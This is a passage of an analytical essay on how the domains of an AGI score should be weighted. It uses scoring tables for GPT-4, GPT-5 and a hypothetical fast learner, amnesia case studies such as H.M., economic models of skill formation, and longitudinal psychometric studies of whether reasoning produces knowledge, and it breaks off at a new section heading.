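Fourati supports the measure by pointing out that the 24% it gives GPT-5 is closer than 58% to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10%. Similarly, GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard reasoning test. This is weak evidence because percentages on different tests have no common scale, and a model's puzzle score can rise quickly even if it still stores nothing.

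A better argument for the measure is that it rewards fixing the worst gap. Fourati simulates a version of GPT-5 with 30% for storage and everything else unchanged. The ordinary average rises by only three points, but the geometric mean, calculated from the domain scores of Hendrycks and colleagues, rises from zero to about 54%. Raising storage from 30% to 100% would increase the geometric mean by only about seven more points. If a little memory is enough to let a system build on its experience, this pattern is more realistic than adding a fixed number of points for each improvement.

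Fourati's measure, however, penalises every gap equally. A system with full marks on everything except storage would score about 38%, and so would one with full marks on everything except hearing. The measure therefore distinguishes amnesia from deafness no better than equal weights do. Models without storage score low because the measure heavily penalises any missing ability, not because it gives learning extra weight.

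### What different weights would change

Rescoring the same systems with different weights shows the effect of the weights themselves. Suppose the fast learner described at the beginning reasons superbly and, this time, has perfect storage, but knows little so far. The table gives its invented scores beside those of GPT-5, along with two sets of weights, also invented for illustration. The learning-heavy weights give 30% to storage and 20% to reasoning, and the knowledge-heavy weights give 20% each to general knowledge, literacy and mathematics. Both sets divide the remaining weight equally among the other domains.

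| Domain | GPT-5 | Fast learner | Learning-heavy weight | Knowledge-heavy weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 90 | 30 | 6.25% | 20% |
| Reading and writing | 100 | 60 | 6.25% | 20% |
| Mathematical ability | 100 | 30 | 6.25% | 20% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 70 | 100 | 20% | 5.71% |
| Working memory | 40 | 90 | 6.25% | 5.71% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 100 | 30% | 5.71% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 50 | 6.25% | 5.71% |
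| Visual processing | 40 | 90 | 6.25% | 5.71% |
| Auditory processing | 60 | 90 | 6.25% | 5.71% |
| Speed | 30 | 60 | 6.25% | 5.71% |

Under the learning-heavy weights, GPT-5 gets 14 points for reasoning and none for storage. Its other eight scores add up to 500 and, weighted at 6.25% each, contribute 31.25 points, for a total of about 45%. The other totals are calculated the same way. Reynolds's weights are illustrative and based on centrality.

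| Way of scoring | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Fast learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 27% | 57% | 70% |
| Reynolds's weights | 30% | 64% | 68% |
| Learning-heavy weights | 17% | 45% | 81% |
| Knowledge-heavy weights | 41% | 74% | 57% |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 0% | 0% | 64% |

GPT-5's score ranges from 45% to 74% depending on the weights. That 29-point range is almost as large as the 30-point improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 over two years, measured with equal weights. A headline that a model is "57% of the way to AGI" therefore depends about as much on the choice of weights as on that improvement.

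The choice of weights has much less effect on the size of the improvement. GPT-5 leads GPT-4 by 28 to 34 points under all four sets of weights, because it improved in reasoning as well as in mathematics and literacy. For these two models, the AGI score is therefore a more reliable measure of progress than of the distance left to AGI. The geometric mean shows no improvement, because it gives both models a score of zero.

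Reynolds recommends publishing the equal-weight score alongside one that uses his weights. He suggests that a difference of more than ten points means the system is uneven, and a difference of less than five means equal weighting did no harm. By this test, equal weighting does no harm for the fast learner, whose score changes by only two points. But the learning-heavy weights raise its score by 11 points and the knowledge-heavy weights lower it by 13, so passing the test shows only that two particular sets of weights give similar scores.

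Whether GPT-5 or the fast learner scores higher does depend on the weights. The fast learner is 13 points ahead with equal weights and 36 ahead with learning-heavy weights, but 17 behind with knowledge-heavy weights. With equal weights, its whole lead comes from reasoning and storage, because the two systems' scores in the other eight domains add up to the same total. General knowledge, literacy and mathematics together make up 30% of the score under equal weights. GPT-5 moves ahead once their combined share passes about 43%, if those three have equal weights and the other seven domains split the rest equally.

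## Whether producing other abilities is a reason for more weight

Judges at a piano competition mark how well each pianist plays that day. A conservatory auditioning the same pianists also wants to know how fast they will improve, so it may admit a weaker player who learns quickly. Neither is making a mistake, because they are judging for different purposes.

A definition of AGI can describe what a system can do now or what it will become able to do. The argument that learning deserves extra weight because it produces other abilities applies directly only to the second kind of definition. Good memory storage may give a system more knowledge next year, but the system can't use that knowledge today. Learning still belongs on a list of present abilities, since a system can learn now, just as it can see or add. The argument is about whether learning should get more weight than it would as one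 ability on that list.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do now, and say their score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate. They name other kinds of AI separately, such as "recursive AI", which could do AI research without people and so produce much more advanced AI. A system's potential could also have its own name or number, so that the AGI score would measure only current abilities.

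### An infant and an adult who cannot form new memories

Infants have few abilities, but they learn a great deal. Heckman, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Complementarity*, studied a home-visiting programme in rural China that enrolled children from the age of six months. They report that children learn from imitation, family and surroundings even without formal teaching. A six-month-old can do almost none of the tasks that Hendrycks and colleagues test, but will probably be able to do most of them in twenty years.

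Giving learning more weight would not make an infant's total score much more accurate. An infant can't talk, so it would score zero on the storage tests whatever their weight. If testers devised a storage test for infants, and one scored 80 on it and zero on everything else, its total would be 8% with equal weights and 24% if storage had 30% of the weight. Neither total describes the infant well. Even 24% greatly overstates what it can do now compared with an adult and greatly understates what it will be able to do at twenty.

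Henry Molaison, long known to researchers only as H.M., was nearly the reverse case. Epileptic seizures had left him unable to work by his late twenties. In September 1953, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both of Molaison's temporal lobes. The seizures became less disabling, but Molaison lost the ability to form most new lasting memories.

*Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reports H.M.'s test results from April 1955. His IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation, and the tests found no problem with his perception, abstract thinking or reasoning. But he scored 67 on a memory scale where the average is about 100. He gave the date as March 1953, and he denied that anyone had spoken to him, though he had been talking to another doctor just before he came in.

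The gap between H.M.'s intelligence and his memory lasted. According to *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I*, his IQ was 116 at age 44 and 112 at age 71 or 72. IQ compares people with others their own age, so these scores mean that he kept up with his peers, but they don't rule out a decline. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* reports that he could hold information in mind for about 30 seconds. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* describes an attempt to teach him eight rare words, such as "quotidian" and "manumit". Seven healthy people needed an average of 7.3 rounds of practice. H.M. had not learned a single word after 20 rounds, and the researchers estimated that he would have needed 335. He could still learn some things, including new motor skills and the layout of his house, according to *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical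 Memory*.

H.M.'s case partly supports both sides. Without storage he gained hardly any new factual knowledge, as the argument from production predicts. But he went on using what he had learned before 1953 for decades after losing the ability that had helped him learn it. Someone could have judged much of what he could do on a given day from his IQ and existing knowledge, but would have needed his memory score to predict what he would be able to do in ten years.

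### What amnesia takes away today

Amnesia limits what a person can do now as well as what they can learn for later, so the feeling most people have when they read about H.M., that he had lost something very important, may not support weighting storage by what it produces. Another of Scoville's patients, a 47-year-old doctor called D.C., had an IQ of 122 and a memory score of 70. He could describe his medical training in minute detail, but after six weeks in hospital he believed he had arrived the night before. Half an hour after drawing a dog and an elephant, he did not recognise the drawings as his own. D.C. also had schizophrenia, which had put him in hospital before the operation, but his memory alone would have kept him from practising medicine. A doctor has to remember in the afternoon what a patient said in the morning, and would need that present ability even if they were retiring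 the next day and had no use for further learning.

Storage might therefore deserve a large weight for what it does directly. Reynolds's point about building on experience is about what storage produces, but he also says that a system without storage lacks something "constitutive", meaning that storage is part of what general intelligence is. If the second claim is right, storage deserves more weight even if it produces no other abilities.

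A less severe case suggests that even a limited memory can have a lot of direct value. Scoville and Milner describe a woman, A.Z., who could not learn any unfamiliar word pairs in their test. But she could give the address of a house where she had worked for only two days, and she earned her living as a domestic worker. She is only one patient, however, and she differed from H.M. and D.C. in other ways.

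### Counting the same learning twice

A critic can object that giving extra weight to the ability to learn counts the same learning twice. A system that learned well in the past knows more now, and it already gets credit for that knowledge in general knowledge, mathematics and literacy.

*The Technology of Skill Formation* (Cunha and Heckman, 2007) gives this objection a formal basis, although its economic model is about children, not AGI scores. In the model, a child's skills at any age depend on the parents, the child's starting point, and all earlier investment in the child, such as time and teaching. Current skills therefore already include the effects of past learning.

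Suppose two systems both score 60 for knowledge. The first learned what it knows while in use and scores 80 for storage. The second got its knowledge from training and scores 0 for storage. If the first system gets extra credit because its knowledge came from its own learning, the critic is right, since both systems know the same amount and their knowledge scores already count it.

The reply is that the first system will keep learning. If it reaches 70 next year and the other stays at 60, today's knowledge scores don't include the extra ten points, so crediting them now doesn't count anything twice. The objection therefore applies to giving storage more weight for the knowledge it has already produced, but not for the knowledge it will produce later.

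The critic can still answer that testers should test both systems again next year, when the ten points will show up under knowledge. This is a good answer if nothing has to be decided before then, but a company choosing a system for a five-year project can't wait and would reasonably want a forecast. The forecast will be useful only if storage scores predict later knowledge.

### A weight based on production

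The extra weight depends on how much one ability adds to another and how much the future matters. The calculation below uses invented numbers to illustrate this, and none of the researchers discussed so far has proposed it.

Let *x* be the list of a system's abilities today. Let *A* be a matrix, a table of numbers that turns this year's abilities into next year's, so that next year's abilities are *Ax*, those of the year after are *A*²*x*, and so on. Let *u* be the direct value of a point of each ability in the year when the system has it. Finally, let *γ* be the discount on the future, a number from 0 to 1. If *γ* is 0.9, a point next year counts for 90% as much as a point today. The total value of the system's abilities, now and later, is

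*ux* + *γuAx* + *γ*²*uA*²*x* + … = *u*(*I* − *γA*)⁻¹*x*.

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of abilities unchanged. The step is the same as for an ordinary geometric series, where 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*), and it also works only if the terms shrink fast enough. Each number in *u*(*I* − *γA*)⁻¹ is the value, over the whole future, of one point of an ability today. Dividing these numbers by their total gives the weights that production would justify.

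In a simple example, a system has only two abilities, reasoning and knowledge, with equal direct value. Each year the system keeps 80% of each, and every point of reasoning also adds 0.2 points of knowledge. The table shows what one point of each ability becomes over three years.

| Years from now | Reasoning left from one point of reasoning | Knowledge it has added | Total | Left from one point of knowledge |
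|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.51 |

A point of reasoning and a point of knowledge both fade over time, but the point of reasoning also produces knowledge. With *γ* at 0.9, the discounted totals over all future years are 5.87 for the point of reasoning and 3.57 for the point of knowledge. Reasoning therefore gets 5.87 ÷ (5.87 + 3.57) = 62% of the weight.

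The next table shows how this share changes with the discount and with the other assumptions.

| Assumptions | *γ* = 0 | *γ* = 0.5 | *γ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above: reasoning adds 0.2 to knowledge, and knowledge adds nothing to reasoning | 50% | 54% | 62% |
| Knowledge adds 0.1 to reasoning | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| Knowledge adds 0.2 to reasoning | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Knowledge adds 0.3 to reasoning | 50% | 48% | 46% |
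| As in the first row, but the system keeps 70% of its reasoning and 90% of its knowledge | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| As in the first row, but knowledge has three times the direct value | 25% | 33% | 49% |

When *γ* is 0, only the present counts, so each ability's weight equals its direct value and producing other abilities adds nothing. The extra weight from production grows as the future counts for more, but it has a limit. Even with no discount, reasoning would get only two thirds of the weight in the first row.

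This range is enough to change the order of the two systems described at the beginning. If storage replaced reasoning in the first row, it would weigh 1.17 times as much as knowledge with *γ* at 0.5 and 1.64 times as much with *γ* at 0.9. The fast learner needs a ratio above 1.2 to rank first, so the knowledgeable system would be ahead at 0.5 and the fast learner at 0.9.

For reasoning to get more weight, production also has to run mostly from reasoning to knowledge. If each adds equally to the other, the weights go back to 50% each, whatever the discount, because both gain the same amount of value. If knowledge adds more to reasoning than reasoning adds to knowledge, the argument from production favours knowledge, as Lenat and Feigenbaum would have expected. Whether knowledge does add more in people is an empirical question.

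An ability that lasts longer is worth more, even if it produces no other abilities. In the fifth row, knowledge outlasts reasoning by just enough to cancel out the advantage reasoning gets from production. This case is relevant to people, whose reasoning tends to decline earlier in life than their knowledge does.

The model is very simple, but psychologists who study how abilities change with age use similar equations. Jolakoski and colleagues base theirs on the same idea, that fluid and crystallized ability each affect their own growth and the other's.

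### Cunha and Heckman's model of skill formation

In Cunha and Heckman's model, a child's skills at the next stage depend on current skills, on the parents' characteristics and on investment:

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *f*ₜ(*h*, *θ*ₜ, *I*ₜ).

Here *θ* is the child's skills, *h* the parents' characteristics and *I* the investment. Current skills can raise later skills of the same or a different kind, which Cunha and Heckman call self-productivity. For example, a child who feels emotionally secure explores more and so learns more. The matrix *A* represents this effect in the simpler model above. The closest published version of that model is probably the linear one that Cunha and Heckman fitted to data in *Formulating, Identifying and Estimating the Technology of Cognitive and Noncognitive Skill Formation* (2008).

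In the illustration, reasoning turns into knowledge by itself. Cunha and Heckman's economic model adds investment, such as teaching. Existing skills also make teaching more effective in their model, so a child with more skill gains more from the same lesson. They call this dynamic complementarity. In the most extreme version, adult skill depends on the smaller of early and late investment, so early investment is wasted if nothing follows it. The value of being able to learn then depends on how much teaching the learner will get. A system with excellent storage might gain very little if its owner used it only for unrelated one-off jobs.

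Heckman and colleagues tested for dynamic complementarity in the Chinese home-visiting programme, which enrolled more than 1,500 children in 111 villages. In the villages that received the programme, a visitor spent an hour a week showing each child's caregiver what to do, and recorded the child's progress. Children joined at different ages, but those of the same age got the same lessons, so the researchers could compare early starters with late ones. Among children of low and normal ability, those with more skill learned faster. This was not true of high-ability children, because most had already mastered each level before its lessons began. An extra point of skill therefore helped some learners more than others, whereas the matrix *A* treats every point alike.

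Cunha, Heckman and Schennach (2010), in *Estimating the Technology of Cognitive and Noncognitive Skill Formation*, estimated how strongly skills affect each other, using an American survey that followed children to age 13 or 14. They divided skills into cognitive ones, measured with tests such as reading and mathematics, and noncognitive ones, measured mainly by reports of the child's temperament and behaviour. The numbers below show roughly how much each skill contributes to skills at the next stage.

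| Effect | Earlier childhood | Later childhood |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive on later cognitive | 0.384 | 0.770 |
| Noncognitive on later noncognitive | 0.526 | 0.748 |
| Noncognitive on later cognitive | 0.071 | 0.009 |
| Cognitive on later noncognitive | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Noncognitive skill helps produce cognitive skill here, but not the reverse. The effect is too small to justify much extra weight for noncognitive skill. As a rough check, these numbers can go into the matrix *A*, with equal direct values and *γ* at 0.9. (It is rough because the economists' equations are not linear.) Noncognitive skill gets 58% of the weight with the numbers for earlier childhood and 49% with those for later childhood. Most of its advantage in earlier childhood comes from lasting better than cognitive skill, since it would get 55% even if it had no effect on cognitive skill.

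Such effects are also hard to measure. When Cunha and colleagues ignored errors in their measures, cognitive skill seemed to improve noncognitive skill as well, with an effect of 0.193 in earlier childhood. In 2007, Cunha and Heckman had summarised earlier estimates in which each kind of skill helped the other, and any weights based on those estimates would have needed revision three years later. None of these results shows whether reasoning produces knowledge or the reverse, because both count as cognitive skill.

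The economists use their model to decide when to invest in children, not to decide how skilled a child is. Parents in the model can spend money on a child early, when it may do more good, or keep it for later and earn interest in the meantime. The best ratio of early to late spending is

[*m* ÷ ((1 − *m*)(1 + *r*))]^(1/(1 − *φ*)).

Here *m* measures how productive early investment is compared with late investment, *r* is the interest rate between the two stages, and *φ* reflects how easily early and late investment can replace each other. Cunha and Heckman write *γ* for *m*, but it isn't a discount. If *m* is 0.6 and *φ* is 0, parents should spend 1.5 times as much early as late when the interest rate is zero, and the same amount at each stage when the rate is 50%. A high interest rate weakens the case for early spending, just as a heavy discount weakens the case for extra weight on learning.

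When the economists choose a scale for their tests, they do come close to weighting skills by what they lead to. A point on a reading test has no natural size, so Cunha and colleagues scaled the scores by how well they predict the years of schooling a person completes by age 19. But the importance of each skill depends on which outcome is used. Noncognitive skills matter more for avoiding crime than for staying in school, so a scale based on crime would favour them more. Weighting an AGI score by future achievements would raise the same problem, because someone would have to decide which achievements count.

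### How far ahead to look

Suppose a company has two identical copies of a fast-learning system. It will shut one down on Friday and use the other for ten years. If the weight given to learning depends on how long each copy will actually be used, learning counts for more in the second copy, and the two get different AGI scores. That makes sense if the company is estimating what each copy is worth to it, but it is a strange result for a definition of general intelligence, since a student who learns quickly does not become less intelligent when diagnosed with a fatal illness.

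A definition could avoid this by using the same period for every system. Identical systems would then get identical scores, but someone would have to choose the period. If *γ* is 0.9 a year, an ability that an infant will have in twenty years counts about 12% as much as one available today, but if *γ* is 0.5, it counts only about a millionth as much. The right discount for a definition of AGI depends on what people want the score for, so it can't be determined from psychology or economics.

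Someone who wants to know what a system will be able to do over the next ten years has a reason to give the ability to learn more weight because it produces other abilities, as long as it adds more to them than they add to it. This is not a reason to give it more weight when judging whether the system is AGI today.

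## Whether reasoning and memory produce knowledge in people

Investment theory claims that reasoning produces knowledge. If so, when two children know the same amount today, the better reasoner should know more in a few years. Psychologists have tested this by following the same people over months or years. Some have also tested the reverse, that among children who reason equally well, those who know more will improve more at reasoning.

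### How to tell which ability comes first

People who reason well usually know a lot too, but a correlation measured at one point in time has several possible explanations. Good reasoners may learn more from the same lessons. Knowledge may give people methods that help on reasoning tests. Or good schools and educated parents may improve both, without either affecting the other.

Most researchers therefore test both abilities at least twice. In a cross-lagged model, they predict each ability at the second test from both abilities at the first:

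knowledge₂ = *a* × knowledge₁ + *b* × reasoning₁

reasoning₂ = *c* × reasoning₁ + *d* × knowledge₁

The numbers *a* and *c* measure how closely people keep their positions relative to each other, and *b* and *d* are the cross-lagged effects. Investment theory predicts that *b* is positive and, in its simplest form, that *d* is zero.

Suppose two twelve-year-olds both score 50 for knowledge, but one scores 60 for reasoning and the other 50. A year later, the better reasoner scores 57 for knowledge and the other 55. Ten extra points of reasoning went with two extra points of knowledge, so *b* is 0.2.

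A latent change score model predicts the gain instead of the later score. Subtracting knowledge₁ from both sides of the first equation gives

change in knowledge = (*a* − 1) × knowledge₁ + *b* × reasoning₁.

The two pupils gained seven points and five points, so *b* is still 0.2. "Latent" refers to the underlying ability, which researchers estimate from several parts of a test to remove some of the measurement error. If they have only one score for each ability, that error remains in the score.

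Researchers usually report these effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores or gains vary. Gains vary much less than scores do, so an effect of 0.2 on gains is not directly comparable with an effect of 0.2 on later scores.

Watkins and Styck (2017), in *A Cross-Lagged Panel Analysis of Psychometric Intelligence and Achievement*, explain that such models can meet two conditions for inferring that one thing causes another, which are that it comes first and that the two vary together. But the models can't rule out every other cause. For example, a parent who reads to a child every evening might improve the child's reasoning this year and their knowledge the next. Only experiments could settle the matter, and Watkins and Styck don't think anyone can run them.

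### Whether better reasoners gain more knowledge

Some of the best evidence for investment theory comes from large samples of schoolchildren. Brandt and Lechner followed 3,778 German pupils from grade 4 to grade 7 and another 4,942 from grade 7 to grade 9. The pupils had taken a short test of matrix puzzles two years before their first reading and mathematics tests. In both groups, the better reasoners made larger gains in both subjects. The effect on reading gains in the older group was 0.20. Reasoning still predicted gains after Brandt and Lechner controlled for the pupils' sex, type of school and parents' occupations. They measured reasoning only once, so they couldn't test whether learning mathematics improved it.

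Thorsen, Gustafsson and Cliffordson (2014), in *The influence of fluid and crystallized intelligence on the development of knowledge*, studied 9,002 Swedish pupils in grades 3, 6 and 9. All were born in 1972 and had received much the same schooling. Fluid reasoning continued to affect crystallized ability in grades 6 and 9, as Cattell would have expected, but it had no direct effect on pupils' marks in school subjects.

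Scherrer and colleagues got a different result when they tested 341 German pupils in grades 7 to 9 at the beginning and end of a school year. Their knowledge test had 64 questions on the natural sciences, humanities and social sciences. Pupils who reasoned better at the beginning did not gain significantly more knowledge over the ten months, and pupils who knew more at the beginning did not improve significantly more in reasoning.

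Their study had only a modest chance of detecting either effect. All the pupils were in the highest track of the German school system, and nearly half were in classes for the gifted, so they probably differed less in reasoning than pupils in general. The reasoning test had a reliability of about 0.7, where 1 would mean no measurement error. Pupils' knowledge at the beginning and end of the year also correlated at 0.92 after correction for error, so earlier knowledge left only about 15% of the differences at the end unexplained.

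A year may be too short to detect the effect. Suppose that pupils who are one standard deviation above average in reasoning gain an extra 0.03 standard deviations of knowledge each year, and that 92% of any lead in knowledge carries over to the next year. Few studies could distinguish 0.03 from zero, but after ten years the lead would be about 0.21 standard deviations. Scherrer and colleagues reviewed eight earlier studies of children and young adults and noticed that those in which reasoning predicted gains in knowledge had often lasted two years or more. Seven of the eight were German and one was Chinese, so the positive results may depend on how particular schools teach.

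Adults seem to fit the theory less well. *The Getting of Wisdom* (Christensen, Batterham and Mackinnon, 2013) followed adults over several rounds of testing and concluded that fluid intelligence does not drive the acquisition of knowledge. This may not contradict Cattell, who expected last year's reasoning to matter most for this year's knowledge in growing children, but not in adults, who have already done most of their investing. But if reasoning produces knowledge mainly in childhood, its role in producing knowledge is a weaker reason to give it more weight.

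### Learning about basketball and wine

Studies of school subjects may overstate how much reasoning contributes to learning, because teachers build lessons around problems that pupils have to work out. David Hambrick (2003) measured what people learned in their own time about basketball during a college season. Those who already knew more about basketball learned more, while fluid reasoning did not predict how much people learned. Similarly, children who know a lot about soccer remember more of a story about a match than other children do, whether or not they do well at school.

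These results fit Lenat and Feigenbaum's view that learners need knowledge first. But basketball fans also watch more games and care more about the results, so their prior knowledge may partly reflect interest and exposure. Reasoning could also have helped the fans learn the game years earlier, and a study that begins after they became knowledgeable can't show whether it did.

Wine is another subject that few schools teach. In research published in 2026, 525 adults took a 68-question wine quiz and a short IQ test online. IQ correlated with wine knowledge at 0.31, and the link was strongest among people who had worked with wine, who had more opportunity to apply their reasoning to the subject. These results are weaker support for investment theory than they may suggest, because the IQ test partly measured knowledge. Its verbal part, which included vocabulary and general knowledge, correlated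 with wine knowledge at 0.37, while the matrix puzzles, its purest measure of fluid reasoning, correlated at only 0.14. The results show that people who know a lot about other things also tend to know more about wine, but they don't show that reasoning produced that knowledge. The adults also took the wine quiz only once, so the results can't show who was learning fastest.

### When people have unequal chances to learn

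Someone who reasons well but moved to Sweden last year will do badly on a Swedish vocabulary test. Including both recent immigrants and native speakers in one sample could hide an effect of reasoning on knowledge, because the knowledge scores would partly measure how long people had lived in the country.

Kvist and Gustafsson (2008) tested investment theory, the idea that people use fluid reasoning to learn everything else. If it is right, fluid reasoning should be nearly identical to the general factor *g* among people with similar opportunities to learn. They gave 17 tests to native Swedes, immigrants from elsewhere in Europe, and immigrants from outside Europe. Within each group, fluid reasoning and *g* correlated almost perfectly. In the combined sample, the correlation was only 0.83.

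This may explain some of the failures to confirm the theory. But each person took the tests only once, and *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues, 2017) describes the evidence as ambiguous. Reasoning would also closely match *g* if some general ability affected every test and reasoning tests happened to measure it best.

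Reasoning tests may also predict learning because they partly measure it. A person who works out a rule in one puzzle can use it in the next, so some people improve during the test. *The Prediction of Students' Academic Performance With Fluid Intelligence* separates this improvement from the part of the score that stays constant. The improvement was the better predictor of both mathematical and verbal performance, especially mathematical. If that is right, part of the apparent effect of reasoning on knowledge comes from an ability to learn quickly, which helps with both the puzzles and schoolwork.

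### Interest and effort

Cattell thought that interest and effort matter too, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. In Brandt and Lechner's older group, conscientious pupils gained slightly more in mathematics, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for family background, sex and type of school. Bergold and Steinmayr (2024), in *The interplay between investment traits and cognitive abilities*, tested 565 German primary pupils over a year. Five traits, including curiosity and enjoyment of thinking, barely predicted gains in reasoning, reading or mathematics. The reverse effect was clearer, as mathematical ability predicted changes in most of the traits, with effects between 0.14 and 0.20.

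Among the older pupils whom Scherrer and colleagues tested, enjoyment of thinking predicted gains in reasoning (0.38) but not in knowledge. Better reasoners also came to enjoy thinking more (0.22).

These studies also bear on whether the effects of reasoning and effort add or multiply. Brandt and Lechner found that letting reasoning and conscientiousness multiply explained an extra 0.1% of the differences in reading in one group, but this effect disappeared when they included family background and the other controls. Ganzach cites a longitudinal study of 4,626 German pupils in which reasoning and interest did multiply. In his own data on more than 11,000 young Americans, reasoning was more strongly associated with mathematical knowledge among people who hoped to stay longer in education, but this was not true of vocabulary. He had only one round of tests and used speed tests as a proxy for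 fluid reasoning.

An additive model therefore describes most pupils' learning about as well as a multiplicative one. This supports fixed weights less than it seems to, because the two models differ most when effort is near zero, and children who have to go to school every day never get close to zero effort.

### Whether knowledge improves reasoning in return

The psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that mental abilities strengthen each other as people grow up, a theory they called mutualism. A larger vocabulary might help someone reason, for example, and better reasoning might help them learn more words. Without assuming that a general ability is the cause, mutualism can explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Abilities that start out unrelated will become correlated if each helps the others grow.

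Kievit and colleagues compared mutualism with investment theory. They tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 on vocabulary and matrix puzzles, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. In the investment theory model, reasoning could affect gains in vocabulary. The mutualism model added only an effect of vocabulary on gains in reasoning, which greatly improved the fit to the data. A third model, in which a single general ability explained both scores, fit the data no better than the investment theory model.

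Reasoning predicted gains in vocabulary in this study, so Cattell was partly right. But vocabulary predicted gains in reasoning at least as well. Kievit and colleagues suggest that words may help people break a puzzle into parts and hold the parts in mind. Alternatively, teachers may move pupils with good vocabularies to more demanding classes. Matrix puzzles may also partly measure verbal strategies, in which case some of the apparent gain in reasoning is a gain in knowledge.

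*Relation between fluid intelligence and mathematics and reading comprehension achievements* (Semeraro, Musso and colleagues, 2023) summarises a meta-analysis by Peng and colleagues (2019), which combined 680 studies and found that fluid reasoning correlated with mathematics at 0.41 and with reading at 0.38. The relation seemed to run in both directions, and it became stronger with age, as mutualism predicts. It was also stronger for word problems and reading comprehension than for basic arithmetic and sounding out words. That may be because harder schoolwork develops reasoning or simply because it requires more of it.

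Two other studies point more towards one-way influence. Watkins and Styck used records of American pupils who were tested twice to see if they qualified for special education. Fiedler, Barton and Kipman (2025), in *Cross-Lagged Relationships Between Cognitive Ability and Math Achievement*, analysed yearly tests from the four grades of German primary school. Both studies measured a broad mental ability instead of fluid reasoning alone.

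| Study | People and interval | Reasoning or broad ability → later knowledge or skill | Knowledge or skill → later reasoning or broad ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kievit and colleagues, vocabulary | 785 people aged 14–25, 1.5 years | 0.14 (on gains) | 0.20 (on gains) |
| Watkins and Styck, reading | 337 pupils, average age 9 at first, 2.9 years | 0.26 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Watkins and Styck, mathematics | The same pupils | 0.39 | 0.23 (not significant) |
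| Fiedler and colleagues, mathematics | 366 pupils, four yearly tests | 0.09 after one year and 0.22 after two, for fourth-grade mathematics | Below 0.20 |

The case for one-way influence is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Watkins and Styck admit that 0.23 is substantial and might have been significant in a larger sample. Fiedler and colleagues dismissed the effects of mathematics on ability because they were below 0.20, their cutoff for practical importance. But including those effects made the model fit better, and one effect they accepted as part of the pattern was only 0.09.

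Their ability test also included vocabulary and arithmetic, so it may predict mathematics partly because it already measures arithmetic. Fiedler and colleagues began with 1,726 children, but only 366 had complete results. If children who changed schools or were often ill developed differently from the rest, the results may not apply to them.

Identical twins provide a better test of the reverse effect, because they share their genes and usually their home. Watkins and Styck describe a study of 1,890 pairs in which differences in reading between twins were related to later differences in intelligence. Neither genes nor parents who read to both children equally could easily explain that, but a teacher or an illness that affected only one twin could. Watkins and Styck also complain that the researchers tested the twins by telephone or over the internet and used different reading tests at different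 ages.

Knowledge seems to help produce other skills too. In two studies that Watkins and Styck review, of 1,079 and 316 children, verbal knowledge predicted later reading comprehension, but reading comprehension did not predict later verbal knowledge. In the AGI score's terms, this would be general knowledge helping to produce literacy.

### How measurement error can look like learning

In 2026, Ren and colleagues reported that fluid reasoning and associative learning improve each other. Associative learning is the ability to form and reorganise connections between pieces of information, so it is closer to memory storage than to knowledge. The researchers tested 160 Chinese primary pupils three times. They used a model that separated each pupil's usual level from fluctuations around it, to see whether a better-than-usual result on one ability preceded a better-than-usual result on the other.

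Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, doubted that these effects were real. They didn't have the original data, so they simulated data with the same correlations, the only information such models use. When they fitted the same kind of model as Ren and colleagues, associative learning predicted later reasoning (0.29), but the effect of reasoning on later associative learning (0.13) was not significant. In a model that did not hold the starting score constant, both effects were close to zero. Another model, with no effect of either ability on the other, fitted the data very well.

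Measurement error alone can make reasoning appear to affect vocabulary. Suppose nobody's abilities change, and two pupils both score 100 on a vocabulary test, but one scores 120 for reasoning and the other 80. Because the two abilities are correlated, the better reasoner probably scored a little below a true vocabulary level of, say, 105 by chance, and the other pupil a little above one of, say, 95. Next year their expected scores are 105 and 95, so the better reasoner appears to have gained five points and the other to have lost five. A cross-lagged model will treat this as an effect of reasoning on vocabulary.

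Sorjonen and colleagues checked for this by running the model backwards. If reasoning improves vocabulary, then of two pupils with the same vocabulary score in the second year, the better reasoner must have started lower. If measurement error created the effect, the better reasoner will tend to have started higher, because the error is now in the second score. In the simulated data, pupils who were better at one ability had started higher on the other, which is what measurement error would produce.

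Their criticism is a persuasive reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the abilities have no effect on each other. Ignoring the starting score can also mislead. If pupils who already know a lot have less left to gain and are also better at reasoning, researchers may miss a real benefit from reasoning unless they compare pupils with the same starting score. With 160 pupils, the data are compatible with either explanation.

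Sorjonen and others had already made a similar objection to the study by Kievit and colleagues. That study had only one vocabulary score and one reasoning score from each round of testing, so it couldn't remove measurement error. The tests were reliable, at 0.90 or above, but people's scores changed so little in a year and a half that even a small error could matter. Brandt and Lechner corrected for measurement error in the reasoning scores but not in the reading and mathematics scores, so part of their effect may be spurious too.

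Reasoning still seems more likely than not to help children and teenagers produce knowledge. The effect appears in large samples over two or more years, and most of the studies that did not find it were small or short, or tested adults. Its size is uncertain and probably modest. The premise that knowledge does little for reasoning has much weaker support. Fewer researchers have looked for an effect of knowledge on reasoning, and several who did found one, though their methods could have made it appear where none existed. If the two effects are about equal, the fact that reasoning helps to produce knowledge is no reason to weight reasoning above knowledge.

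### Children who forget events but learn facts

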